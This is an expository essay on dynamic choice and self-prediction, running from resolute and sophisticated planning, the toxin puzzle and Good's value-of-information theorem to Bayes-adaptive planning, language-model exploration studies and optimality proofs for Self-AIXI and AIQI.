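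Suppose the agent first faces a 66 percent risk of getting nothing. If it avoids that, it can choose between a certain $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. At the start it plans to gamble, because it prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. Once the risk has passed, it prefers the certain $2,400, even though its plan already allowed for this outcome.

McClennen adds a third option at the start, a 34 percent chance of $2,401 with $1 otherwise. The agent likes this less than the plan to gamble but more than a 34 percent chance of $2,400. A naive agent turns it down, changes its plan midway, and in every case ends up with $1 less than the third option would have given. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and takes the third option. A resolute agent turns it down and gambles if it gets the chance.

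The economist Peter Hammond blames departures from a plan on the agent's preferences. His theory of rational choice, called consequentialism, holds that only the consequences still open to an agent should affect its choice. It is separate from the moral theory of the same name. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) treats an agent at any later point as facing a new decision tree, and asks which preferences would let it avoid regrettable consequences in every finite tree.

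The agent in the example makes the later choice without regard to its earlier plan and takes the $2,400. Over the whole tree, this gives it a 34 percent chance of $2,400, although it would prefer the 33 percent chance of $2,500 that it could have had. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such conflicts in all trees if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a similar condition for events without given probabilities. Such an agent does not need resolve. Hammond also gives plans very little importance, because an agent can revise everything in a plan except its first move. He calls inconsistency between successive plans "really irrelevant" to what the agent does.

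Hammond's argument needs more than one premise, and his critics reject different ones. Besides consistency between plan and action, Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, lists consequentialism and the assumption that an agent cares only about the overall probability of each prize, not about how many stages of chance lead to it.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects consequentialism. His best-known example is a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. If the mother treated this as a new decision tree, she would agree, since she still prefers a toss to giving the gift to Abigail directly. She refuses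 because Benjamin has had his chance. Machina's agent likewise still takes account of the 66 percent risk after surviving it, so it continues to compare a 33 percent chance of $2,500 with a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and gambles as planned.

Defenders of expected utility often reply that the mother's preferences satisfy the independence axiom if the outcomes are described fully, because getting a gift after a fair toss differs from getting it without one. But unless such redescriptions are limited, almost any preferences would satisfy the axiom.

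McClennen rejects separability, which requires an agent to choose at a later point as it would if the remaining options were all it had ever faced. Lotito regards McClennen's solution and Machina's as substantially equivalent, though different in form. Etchart-Vincent finds a psychological difference between them that matches the two readings of resoluteness. Machina's agent keeps to its plan without effort because its preferences depend on the past, whereas McClennen's agent has to hold itself to the plan, and its selves do so because they see that they all gain.

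Sophisticated agents keep separability but give up the condition that it should make no difference whether an agent chooses a whole plan at once or step by step. In the example, a sophisticated agent would choose to gamble if a machine carried out the plan for it.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, uses a different decision tree to argue against violating independence. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Suppose that people with both preferences would pay $1 to get the gamble they prefer in each pair, and that a coin toss decides which pair they face. They will then pay whichever way the coin lands. Before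 the toss, this gives them a 5 percent chance of $5 million, a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing, less $1. Never paying would have given them the same chances and saved them $1.

Gustafsson assumes that, at any point it reaches, a rational agent never follows a plan if it prefers the prospect of another plan available there. A resolute agent avoids the loss by deciding before the toss never to pay and keeping to that decision.

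An agent that stops forecasting its later choices one by one may have to do more planning, though there are ways to reduce the work. Backward induction works because an agent can settle each later choice without looking at the rest of the tree, which an agent like Machina's or McClennen's cannot do. Etchart-Vincent points out that such an agent may have to compare a huge number of complete plans. With ten separate two-way choices, there are 1,024 plans, whereas backward induction needs only ten comparisons.

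### The toxin puzzle and Bratman's account of intentions

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which a person benefits from forming a plan but not from carrying it out. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, she will be paid before she is due to drink, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. She may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking.

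Most people would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars, but by the afternoon, drinking it brings no money and causes a day of illness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person presumably cannot intend to drink if she is confident that she won't. Her self-prediction therefore limits which plans she can adopt, as well as helping her choose between them.

Gauthier and McClennen both accept that she should drink, because she does best by deliberating in a way that keeps to plans she did well to adopt, and this plan was worth a million dollars. Other philosophers find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the whole approach.

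In Michael Bratman's account of intention, people use plans to organize their reasoning, and there is rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. A planner should also consider how she will see the matter when the plan is finished and, other things being equal, avoid changes she will regret.

Bratman applies this to Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he always prefers to move up one more, yet the highest settings are so painful that he would rather have stayed at 0. If he follows his preference every week, he will end up at a setting he finds unacceptable and regret it, so on Bratman's account he should pick a stopping point in advance and keep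 to it. The television viewer has the same reason to stop after one episode.

There is no such reason to drink the toxin. Someone who has the money and doesn't drink has nothing to regret that evening, so Bratman denies that she should drink. His planner can therefore rely on its later self to keep only some plans, and it has to predict what it will regret in order to know which ones.

More recently, Bratman has moved away from the idea that a rational person acts against her current preferences. He suggests that when she should keep to a plan, there may be rational pressure on her to change those preferences, which brings him closer to the second reading of resoluteness.

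Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that a prior plan is needed. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web can always browse for one more second without missing the deadline. She needs to stop in time to finish, but it doesn't matter exactly when, or whether she chose the moment in advance. To count on finishing, she only has to predict that she will stop within an acceptable range of times.

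### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the standard example in the debate between actualism and possibilism. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although he could, and that is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an acceptable review.

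Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, who think that a person should choose based on what he would actually do later. They conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists think that he should choose based on what he could do. They conclude that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him.

The main argument for actualism is that if the professor accepts, there will be no review, and the author and readers will be worse off. Possibilists object that actualism lets him use his laziness as an excuse. Jackson and Pargetter, who defend actualism, agree that he ought to both accept and write the review, since that is better than not doing so, but deny that he ought to accept. Many philosophers find it hard to see how someone could be obliged to do two things together but not obliged to do the first.

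Actualist advice matches what a sophisticated planner does, but a possibilist isn't necessarily a naive planner. A naive planner mispredicts his own later choices, whereas a possibilist may know that the professor won't write the review and still think that this makes no difference to what the professor ought to do. A resolute planner who agrees to write the review expects to write it.

Douglas Portmore has defended a position between the two, on which the options that matter are those a person can secure by the intentions he forms now. On this view, the professor ought to accept if he could form an intention today that would lead him to write the review, and decline if he would procrastinate whatever he intended, so he needs to know whether resolving now would work.

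### Whether the plan will be kept

A planner who relies on resolve therefore still has to predict her later choices if she may depart from the plan. Resolve can reduce that prediction to a single number, the probability that she will keep to the plan. If the television viewer values watching one episode at 10, none at 5 and two at 0, this probability has to be above 0.5 for her to start watching, as in the choice between options A and B. A naive planner takes the probability to be 1, and the sophisticated planner in the original example takes it to be 0.

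The stakes determine how accurate the probability estimate must be. Lotito describes Hammond's example of a person who would most like to use a drug for a while and stop before it does harm, would next prefer to abstain, and would least like to become an addict. Suppose that these outcomes are worth 10, 9 and −90. Starting is then worthwhile only if the probability of stopping is above 0.99. Someone who estimates it at 0.995 when it is 0.9 would start, and would face a one-in-ten chance of addiction. The same error would make no difference to the television viewer.

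The length of a plan also affects the chance of completing it. A person who resists each temptation nine times out of ten will get through ten independent temptations only about 35 percent of the time. She can calculate this from a separate forecast for each temptation, or estimate it from how often she has completed similar plans.

A person's resolve may depend on what she predicts she will do. Etchart-Vincent discusses the psychiatrist George Ainslie's suggestion that people resist temptation by making private rules, which work only while they are kept strictly. Each lapse sets a precedent that makes the next one easier. The viewer who stops today therefore has better grounds to expect that she will stop tomorrow, which gives her another reason to stop today. If she expects to fail tomorrow, she loses that reason. Her prediction can thus help make itself true, as with the two-step agent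 whose selves could settle on either of two equilibria. The philosopher Jon Elster was more pessimistic. He thought that some states of mind, such as sleep or spontaneity, cannot be reached by trying, and that resolve may be one of them.

An agent like Machina's, whose preferences already support the plan, doesn't need a separate estimate of its willpower, as long as it correctly expects its later preferences to support the plan too.

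### Probabilities for one's own acts

Some philosophers argue that a person deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to her own options. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should not contain such probabilities, and Isaac Levi summed up a similar view in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Spohn and Levi argue that a person's bets on her own choices don't reveal how likely she thinks those choices are. Suppose that a customer thinks it 90 percent likely that she will order tea, which she slightly prefers to coffee. Someone offers to sell her, for $1, a ticket that pays $5 if she orders coffee. She can buy the ticket, order coffee and make $4. Her willingness to buy shows how little she minds having coffee, whatever she thought her chance of ordering it was. Spohn and Levi also argue that the probability would be useless to her, since she chooses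 by comparing what each drink would give her.

Levi also has an argument about what counts as an option. If the customer is certain that she will choose rationally, and can see that tea is better, she must be certain that she won't order coffee. But in Levi's view, an act she is certain she won't perform is no longer an option for her, so she would have nothing to decide.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in 2002, and Alan Hájek, in 2016, defended assigning probabilities to acts one is still deliberating about. The betting argument shows that offering someone a bet on her own act can change what she does, but she can have a degree of belief that bets measure badly. A probability that is useless for one decision may also be useful for another. Someone still choosing between two restaurants, for example, may use the probability that she will pick one of them to decide whether to reserve a table there. And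 a person can be certain that she won't do something she knows she could do, as most people on a balcony are certain that they won't jump.

The dispute concerns acts that a person is deciding on now. Levi accepted that people can predict acts they are not currently deliberating about, including their own later choices, and a sophisticated planner needs only predictions of this kind. At the start of her break, the viewer can predict what she will choose after the first episode and leave that decision to her later self.

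Resolute choice makes it harder to separate what an agent decides from what she predicts. If the viewer is choosing a whole plan now, then stopping after one episode is part of what she is deciding, and on Levi's view she cannot give it a probability. She can avoid this by describing her present options more narrowly, as adopting the plan and starting to watch. Stopping is then a later act, to which she can assign a probability. In the toxin puzzle, the agent cannot separate the two so cleanly. At midnight she has to decide to drink the toxin the next afternoon, and she can do so only if she doesn't already expect to refuse it.

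## Proofs that information is worth having, and what they assume about later choices

Gathering information before a choice is a two-step plan in which the agent looks and then chooses. Looking is worth something only if the later choice uses what the agent saw. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that looking never lowers an agent's expected utility if it takes no money, time or effort. The proof relies on a prediction about what the agent will do after looking, though no term in its formulas represents that prediction.

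### Good's theorem

Suppose that an agent can choose an act a now, or first run a free test with possible results e and then choose among the same acts. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given result e. An agent that chooses now has to use the same act whatever the result would have been, so the best it can expect is

max over a of [ Σ P(e) · EU(a | e) ],

where the sum runs over the possible results. An agent that runs the test first can pick the best act for each result, which gives

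Σ P(e) · [ max over a of EU(a | e) ].

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first. For each result, the best act is at least as good as the act the agent would have fixed in advance, so the average is at least as high. The two are equal only if a single act is best under every result the agent thinks possible.

For example, suppose two states are equally likely. Act A pays 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and act B pays 6 in both. Without information, A pays 5 on average, so the agent takes B and gets 6. If it learns the state first, it takes A in the first state and B in the second, for an average of 8, so learning the state is worth 2.

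That figure of 8 depends on what the agent does after the test. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms assumes the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and that it will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. His example of the first assumption failing is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update as if the test had come out the other way. His example of the second failing is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the test and then picks the worst act available.

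The agent does not need to know how she will learn. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that leaves her less than certain, such as a glimpse in bad light. Skyrms assumes nothing about the learning except that the agent trusts it. If she trusts her later beliefs in this sense, she will say now that, supposing tomorrow morning she is 70 percent sure of rain, rain is 70 percent likely. If she is also certain that she will choose well, she does not need to forecast what she will believe or do to know that learning cannot hurt. To know how much a particular test is worth, she still has to work out what she would choose after each result.

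### How reliable the later self has to be

Now suppose that the later self in the example acts rightly on the information only with probability q, and otherwise takes the wrong option. Acting rightly yields 8 on average. Acting wrongly means taking B in the first state and A in the second, for an average of (6 + 0)/2 = 3. The value of learning first is therefore

8q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 5q,

which exceeds 6 only when q is above 0.6. An agent that expects to use the information correctly half the time should decline it and take B.

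Information can do harm when it may lead the later self to choose something worse than the agent's present best option. Not every unreliable later self does this. If it sometimes ignored the test and took B, the value would be 8q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 2q, which is never below 6. The agent therefore has to estimate both how often its later self will err and how much worse the outcome will be when it does.

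Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, gives a similar example in which the error lies in the updating. Ann will bet on the second of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. She can decline to bet, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or make a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Seeing the first flip would rightly make her two-thirds confident that the second will match it, and the small bet would then be worth 1/3. But she thinks that with probability ε she will overreact, become 90 percent confident and make the large bet, which is worth −2 by her present standards. Looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7. (At exactly 90 percent the two bets look equally good, so the example needs a slightly stronger overreaction.)

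Ann refuses the information because she isn't certain that she will update perfectly, even though she may always do so. Neth argues that a reasonable agent should never be certain of this. Ann could have a stroke, or she may have watched her friends commit the gambler's fallacy. An agent that gave such failures a probability of zero could never raise that probability by Bayes' rule, even after learning that it had taken a drug that impairs reasoning. Neth uses the same idea to explain why teachers grade papers without seeing names and why some investors avoid checking their shares every day, though he allows that other explanations are possible.

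An agent that doubts its later self can sometimes use information without learning it. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow defend Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent makes its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. In the A and B example, the agent could program a machine to detect the state and take A in the first and B in the second, which gives 8 whatever q is. The principle holds because the machine can also be set to do the same thing in both states, so it only adds options. Good's theorem follows when the later self is as dependable as the machine. Relying on an unreliable later self instead reduces the agent's payoff by 8 − (3 + 5q) = 5(1 − q).

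### When rational agents decline free information

A later self can also reason perfectly but want something different. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study an agent with time-inconsistent preferences that consumes something with unknown effects on its future welfare. They show that if the agent cannot commit to its later consumption and learning, it may stop learning even though learning is free.

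An agent with present bias can be better off without information. Suppose that a treat gives pleasure worth 4 tomorrow and does harm worth 5 or 13 the day after, with equal probability, and that the agent counts everything after the current day at half value. Today the agent would rather skip the treat in either case. Tomorrow, if it has learned nothing more, it will compare 4 with half the expected harm, 4.5, and abstain. If it learns that the harm is only 5, it will compare 4 with 2.5 and indulge, so by today's preferences it is better off not finding out. Brocas (2000) reviews related models and describes agents that make irreversible investments at an expected loss, only to prevent themselves from acting on information that would arrive later.

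Good's proof can also fail when the later self is rational and loyal, because it assumes that the test changes only what the agent believes. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to make sure. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who could learn who the villain of a crime novel is before deciding whether to read it. Pruss (2026) makes the assumption precise by requiring that, given each particular result, a bet is worth the same whether or not the agent ran the test. Requiring equal expected value without holding the result fixed would be too strict, since even peeking at a tossed coin would violate it, because someone who has peeked and bets on heads has almost certainly seen heads.

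Good's proof also assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on what the agent does, which fails when someone has predicted the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Evidential decision theory, which values an act partly by what it indicates about the world, recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside first, and supposes that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. An agent following evidential theory knows that if she looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. People who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, so she treats looking as evidence that it is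 empty and refuses the offer.

Good's theorem also has exceptions under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would take if nothing favored either, and puts $1 in that box. The person can read a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90 percent reliable. If she reads it, she will follow it and expect 90 cents, but if she doesn't, she is sure to get the dollar, because she will take the box the psychologist predicted. Good's formula would value the uninformed choice at only 50 cents, because it rates each box by her present beliefs and leaves out what her choice reveals about where the dollar is.

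Ahmed and Salow's clock example concerns observation itself. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step. She can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the position is odd, or a similar ticket for even. If the hand is at 53, her glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so she buys the even ticket and loses. Similarly, if the hand is at an even position, she buys the odd ticket and loses. Knowing this in advance, she should not look. Good's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the things she might learn exclude one another, and here they overlap.

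Critics can reply that a person always knows what her evidence is, and if she did here, she could work out the exact position. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle whether people always know their evidence, but they answer that this is far from obvious, so a theorem that depends on it is not the platitude it seems to be. Another objection is that she could not act on evidence she doesn't know she has. They reply that an agent can act on a belief without knowing it has that belief. In an old philosophical example, a dog smells no quarry on two of three paths and sets off down the third. Their case also needs her belief to be spread fairly evenly across the possible positions, because a person whose glance made her 80 percent confident of the true position would do well to look.

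Finally, the proof needs the independence axiom, which agents with the preferences in Gustafsson's example violate. Suppose that in each of its two choices, such an agent has two options that give the same result if a particular likely outcome occurs, and it can first learn whether that outcome has been ruled out. In at least one of the choices, the answer will lead it away from the option it now prefers, so it would rather not know. As Ahmed and Salow note, this assumes a sophisticated chooser. A resolute chooser could learn the answer and keep to its plan.

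### Planning to explore

An agent that plans its own exploration, rather than being offered a test, has to work out for itself that a test is worth taking. An open-loop planner, which compares fixed sequences of actions, cannot do this. Suppose that in the example the test takes up the first step and reduces the payoff by 0.5. Testing and then taking A is worth 4.5, testing and then taking B is worth 5.5, and taking B without testing is worth 6, so the open-loop planner never tests. A closed-loop planner can also consider testing and then taking whichever act suits the result, which is worth 7.5. Replanning after every observation doesn't solve the problem, because the open-loop planner rejects the test before it has anything new to plan with.

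A Bayes-adaptive planner solves it by treating its own beliefs as part of the state. If b is its present belief, Bellman's equation becomes

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ],

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, o is a possible observation and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces from b after action a and observation o. In the example, b is the probability of the first state, and the value of the final choice is the larger of 10b and 6. The test moves b from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, with values of 10 and 6, and so yields 8 before its cost. The equation contains both of Good's assumptions. Bayes' rule fixes b′, and the maximum inside V(b′) means that the later self will choose well.

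The planner explores without a bonus for curiosity. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.55 on every pull, and another pays 1 at an unknown rate and 0 otherwise, with all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely. With one pull left, the known machine is better, since the other pays 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, the planner should start with the unknown machine. If it pays 1, its expected rate rises to 2/3 and the planner pulls it again. Otherwise, the planner switches to the known machine. The expected total is 0.5 + (0.667 + 0.55)/2, or about 1.108, against 1.10 for pulling the known machine twice.

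The drawback is the number of beliefs the planner may have to consider. For ten machines of the unknown kind, a belief consists of the wins and losses recorded for each, and after 100 pulls there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible records. Champion, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Branching Time Active Inference* that even the number of action sequences alone grows exponentially with the horizon. Four actions over ten steps make about a million sequences. If each action can lead to two observations, there are about a billion branches.

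In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a way to avoid most of this work in one class of problems. Suppose the agent has a single machine and can give it up at any time for a fixed payment per step. The machine's Gittins index is the payment at which the agent would be indifferent between trying the machine and taking the payment from the start. Gittins proved that pulling the machine with the highest index is optimal. To calculate each index, the agent only has to predict when it would give up on that machine, not how it would move among all ten, so ten small problems replace one huge one. With a discount factor of 0.9, an untried machine with an average payout of 0.5 has an index of about 0.70, so the agent should prefer it to a certain 0.65 per step. The result requires geometric discounting and machines that stay unchanged while unused, and it fails if the agent can learn about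 one machine by pulling another.

One-step lookahead is cruder and applies more widely. The planner plans as if it will make one more observation and then stop learning, so it needs to predict its beliefs only one step ahead. The same shortcut is useful for deciding how long to think. It fails when one observation is worth nothing but several together are worth having. Suppose that in the example each test identifies the state correctly 58 percent of the time. A single result can raise the value of A only to 5.8, which is still below 6, so one test is worth nothing and a planner that looks one step ahead never runs it. But two results pointing to the first state would raise the value of A to about 6.56, which makes a pair of tests worth about 0.14.

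### Sophisticated inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference describes perception and action as two forms of inference. An agent rates its options by their expected free energy, which is low when the predicted outcomes match its preferences and when acting will reduce its uncertainty. Most versions rated fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) replaced these with a search over what the agent would believe after each action and possible observation, and what it would then do.

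They illustrate the difference with a three-armed game. Either the left or the right arm pays and the other loses, and the player cannot switch after committing to one. The central arm pays nothing but reveals which arm pays. An unsophisticated agent chooses the central arm only because it values resolving uncertainty. A sophisticated agent works out that it will then choose the arm the signal points to and win, and it counts those winnings toward the value of the central arm.

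Friston and colleagues say the game defeats agents based on Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but that is true only of fixed sequences. A Bayes-adaptive planner would choose the central arm because it increases the expected winnings, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces to Bayes-adaptive planning when the agent always takes its top-rated action. They borrow the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it describes a planner that predicts changes in its own preferences, but their agent predicts changes in its beliefs.

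This kind of search can stay manageable by skipping branches that the agent considers improbable. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (July 2026), Nuijten and de Vries asked whether the agent needs the search at all. Their alternative infers a joint probability distribution over future states and actions, in which each later action can depend on the state before it. They tested it in a small maze with two possible goals. The agent can take a safe exit for a reward of 0.33 or try for a goal, which gives a reward of 1 if it is the right one and −1 if it is not. A cue reveals the right goal but then moves the agent to a random location, so no fixed list of moves works from there.

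Over 100 episodes, joint inference reached the best outcome in 98 percent, sophisticated inference in 95 percent, and open-loop planning in 12 percent. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. Another version of joint inference kept the drive to seek information but made later actions independent of later states. It visited the cue in every episode but reached the best outcome in only 1 percent. This version replanned after every step, so its failure came from being unable to represent, while planning, how its later moves would depend on what it found.

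Removing the drive to seek information also led to failure. One such version never visited the cue and found the right goal 44 percent of the time. This is probably because its planned later actions could depend on which goal was right even if it skipped the cue, so it counted on knowledge it would not have. An agent that correctly predicts what it will know can work out the cue's value from the reward alone.

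Nuijten and de Vries do not claim that joint inference takes less computation, and their agent ran 1,000 optimization steps before each move in a maze with seven locations. The agent doesn't use a search tree, but it still predicts its own behavior in detail, with a probability for each action in each state it might reach.

### Exploration by language models

Language models can fail to explore even when they can state how to do it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on slot-machine problems. The models tended to settle early on the best option they had tried and leave others untested. When told to write out a standard exploration rule and calculate which option it selected, a model usually calculated correctly but often chose the option that had paid best so far anyway. This violates Good's second assumption, that the later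 self will choose what its information supports. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and brought their choices closer to their calculations.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most of the models did worse than people, but OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did not. Both experiments used models released in 2024, and newer models may explore better.

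## Theorems about ideal agents that predict their own actions

A Bayes-adaptive planner learns about the world but assumes that it will choose well later. Several theorists have designed ideal agents that drop this assumption and learn to predict their own behavior from their own history. Theorems about these agents show what self-prediction can achieve with unlimited computing power.

AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, assumes that every later action will be the best one available, as Bellman's equation does, instead of predicting its own actions. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, which no computer could run, in 2000. He gave it a mixture of every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler programs. AIXI reweights the mixture by Bayes' rule after each observation, searches all future sequences of actions and observations, and takes the first action of the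 best plan.

That assumption can fail even when the reasoning is perfect. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own actions and never learns to predict them. Hutter had earlier suggested, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treating the agent's own actions as random variables instead.

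### How Self-AIXI works

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed Self-AIXI. Its model of the world is AIXI's mixture of environments, and its model of itself is a mixture of policies, each of which is a hypothesis about how the agent behaves. Write h for the history so far and ω(π | h) for the weight of policy π. The agent's prediction of its own next action is

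ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h),

where the sum runs over the policies. After taking action a, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h), so the policies that gave that action a high probability gain weight.

Self-AIXI estimates the total reward from taking each available action now and letting the mixture ζ, its prediction of its own behavior, choose all later actions. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, so it optimizes only its next action. This resembles the backgammon program that valued moves by rollouts, except that Self-AIXI learns the policy for later moves by observing its own actions. By its own estimates, each action it takes is at least as good as what the mixture would have done on average, so the mixture has small improvements to learn from.

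Catt and colleagues compared a computable approximation of Self-AIXI with a similar approximation of AIXI in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

Suppose that Self-AIXI repeatedly chooses between option A, which gives 5, and option B, which leads to a second choice between 10 and 0. It considers two hypotheses about itself, that it takes the 10 with probability 0.9 or that it does so with probability 0.4. If it gives them equal weight, it predicts that it will take the 10 with probability 0.65, so it values B at 6.5. It chooses B, takes the 10, and raises its predicted probability of taking the 10 next time to about 0.75.

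If it instead starts with a weight of only 0.1 on the first hypothesis, it predicts a probability of 0.45 that it will take the 10, values B at 4.5 and chooses A. It would have taken the 10, but it never learns this because it never reaches the second choice. Self-AIXI's value for B leaves out what it would learn about itself by choosing B, because its estimates assume that the mixture, rather than an improved version of the agent, will make the later choices.

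### The dispute over the optimality proof

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Their proof rules out cases like the one above by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This condition limits the agent's shortfall, which is how far it would fall below the best possible reward after a given action. On average, the largest shortfall after any action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the largest shortfall can be at most about 11 percent greater than the shortfall after the action taken. The example violates this condition because there is no shortfall after A, but after B the agent's forecast is 5.5 below the best available.

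Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". He gives the example of an agent that swims very well and wants to get from one island to another. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but once in the water the agent could also choose to sink. An agent that isn't sure it would swim may never jump, and so never learn that it would have swum. The condition in effect assumes the agent already knows it would swim.

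*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contains a full counterexample. In a simple version, the agent moves up or down at each step. Moving up gives a reward of 0.85 if the agent has never moved down, and 0 otherwise. The first move down gives 0, and each further consecutive move down gives 1. With γ = 0.9, always moving up has a value of 8.5 and always moving down has a value of 9. Suppose Self-AIXI has only moved up so far and predicts that it will keep doing so whatever happens. It then expects a total reward of 0 from moving down, because it predicts that it would move up afterwards. So it moves up, which confirms its prediction.

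Looking further ahead does not solve the problem in general. For an agent that optimizes its next k actions and then relies on its self-prediction, the paper constructs an environment in which the benefit of moving down comes only after k steps. An agent that plans over its whole future with an accurate model of this environment would move down.

Wyeth tried to replace the disputed condition with the more transparent assumption that the agent is nearly certain it will keep choosing as it does now. He has since marked the resulting theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The agent may correctly predict everything it will actually do and still underestimate the value of an action it never takes, because it is wrong about what it would do afterwards.

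*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) solves the problem by making the agent explore. Its version of Self-AIXI picks an action at random with a small probability τ. In the A and B example, if τ is 0.2, the agent chooses B by accident one time in ten. If it takes the 10 on its first two visits, its prediction rises from 0.45 to 0.58, and from then on it chooses B deliberately. In the up-and-down example, a single accidental move down shows the agent that it prefers to keep moving down.

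The proof uses an inequality that limits the total loss of an agent that improves only its next action. If no single change of action would gain more than g at any point, the policy falls short of the best by at most g/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and g = 0.01, that is 0.1. This condition is close to the test for an equilibrium among successive selves, but here the selves share one goal, so a policy that passes the test in every situation is also optimal. The difficulty is that the agent must predict its own actions accurately even in situations that its policy would avoid. Random exploration makes sure that it sometimes enters them.

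The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different agents. The counterexample needs an agent that never tries the other action, while Kim and Lee's agent takes every action with probability at least τ divided by the number of actions. The two proofs also use different standards. Catt and colleagues wanted Self-AIXI to match AIXI. Kim and Lee require the agent to come within a fixed margin of the best possible performance in its environment, and they point out that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for every small margin. Exploration also reduces performance, so their agent only gets close to the optimum, and how close depends on τ.

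### AIQI and the prediction of a single number

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent with much coarser self-prediction. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total reward it will receive over the next H steps. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it occasionally explores at random. It has no mixture of environments or policies, and it never simulates the world or its own later actions.

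The agent learns these predictions from its history. H steps after an action, it records the reward it received over those steps. It weights hypotheses about how reward depends on history and action by how well they predicted the recorded rewards. The reward depends partly on what the agent does during the H steps, so the prediction is a self-prediction, although the agent cannot separate its own contribution from the world's.

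Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes arbitrarily close to optimal if its settings are fine enough, and their conditions show which settings suffice. For example, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, AIQI ends up within 0.1 of optimal if it predicts reward over 66 steps, rounds it to one of 1,000 levels, and explores on one step in a thousand. The rounded reward takes only about ten bits to store, but predicting it from AIQI's entire history may require unlimited computation.

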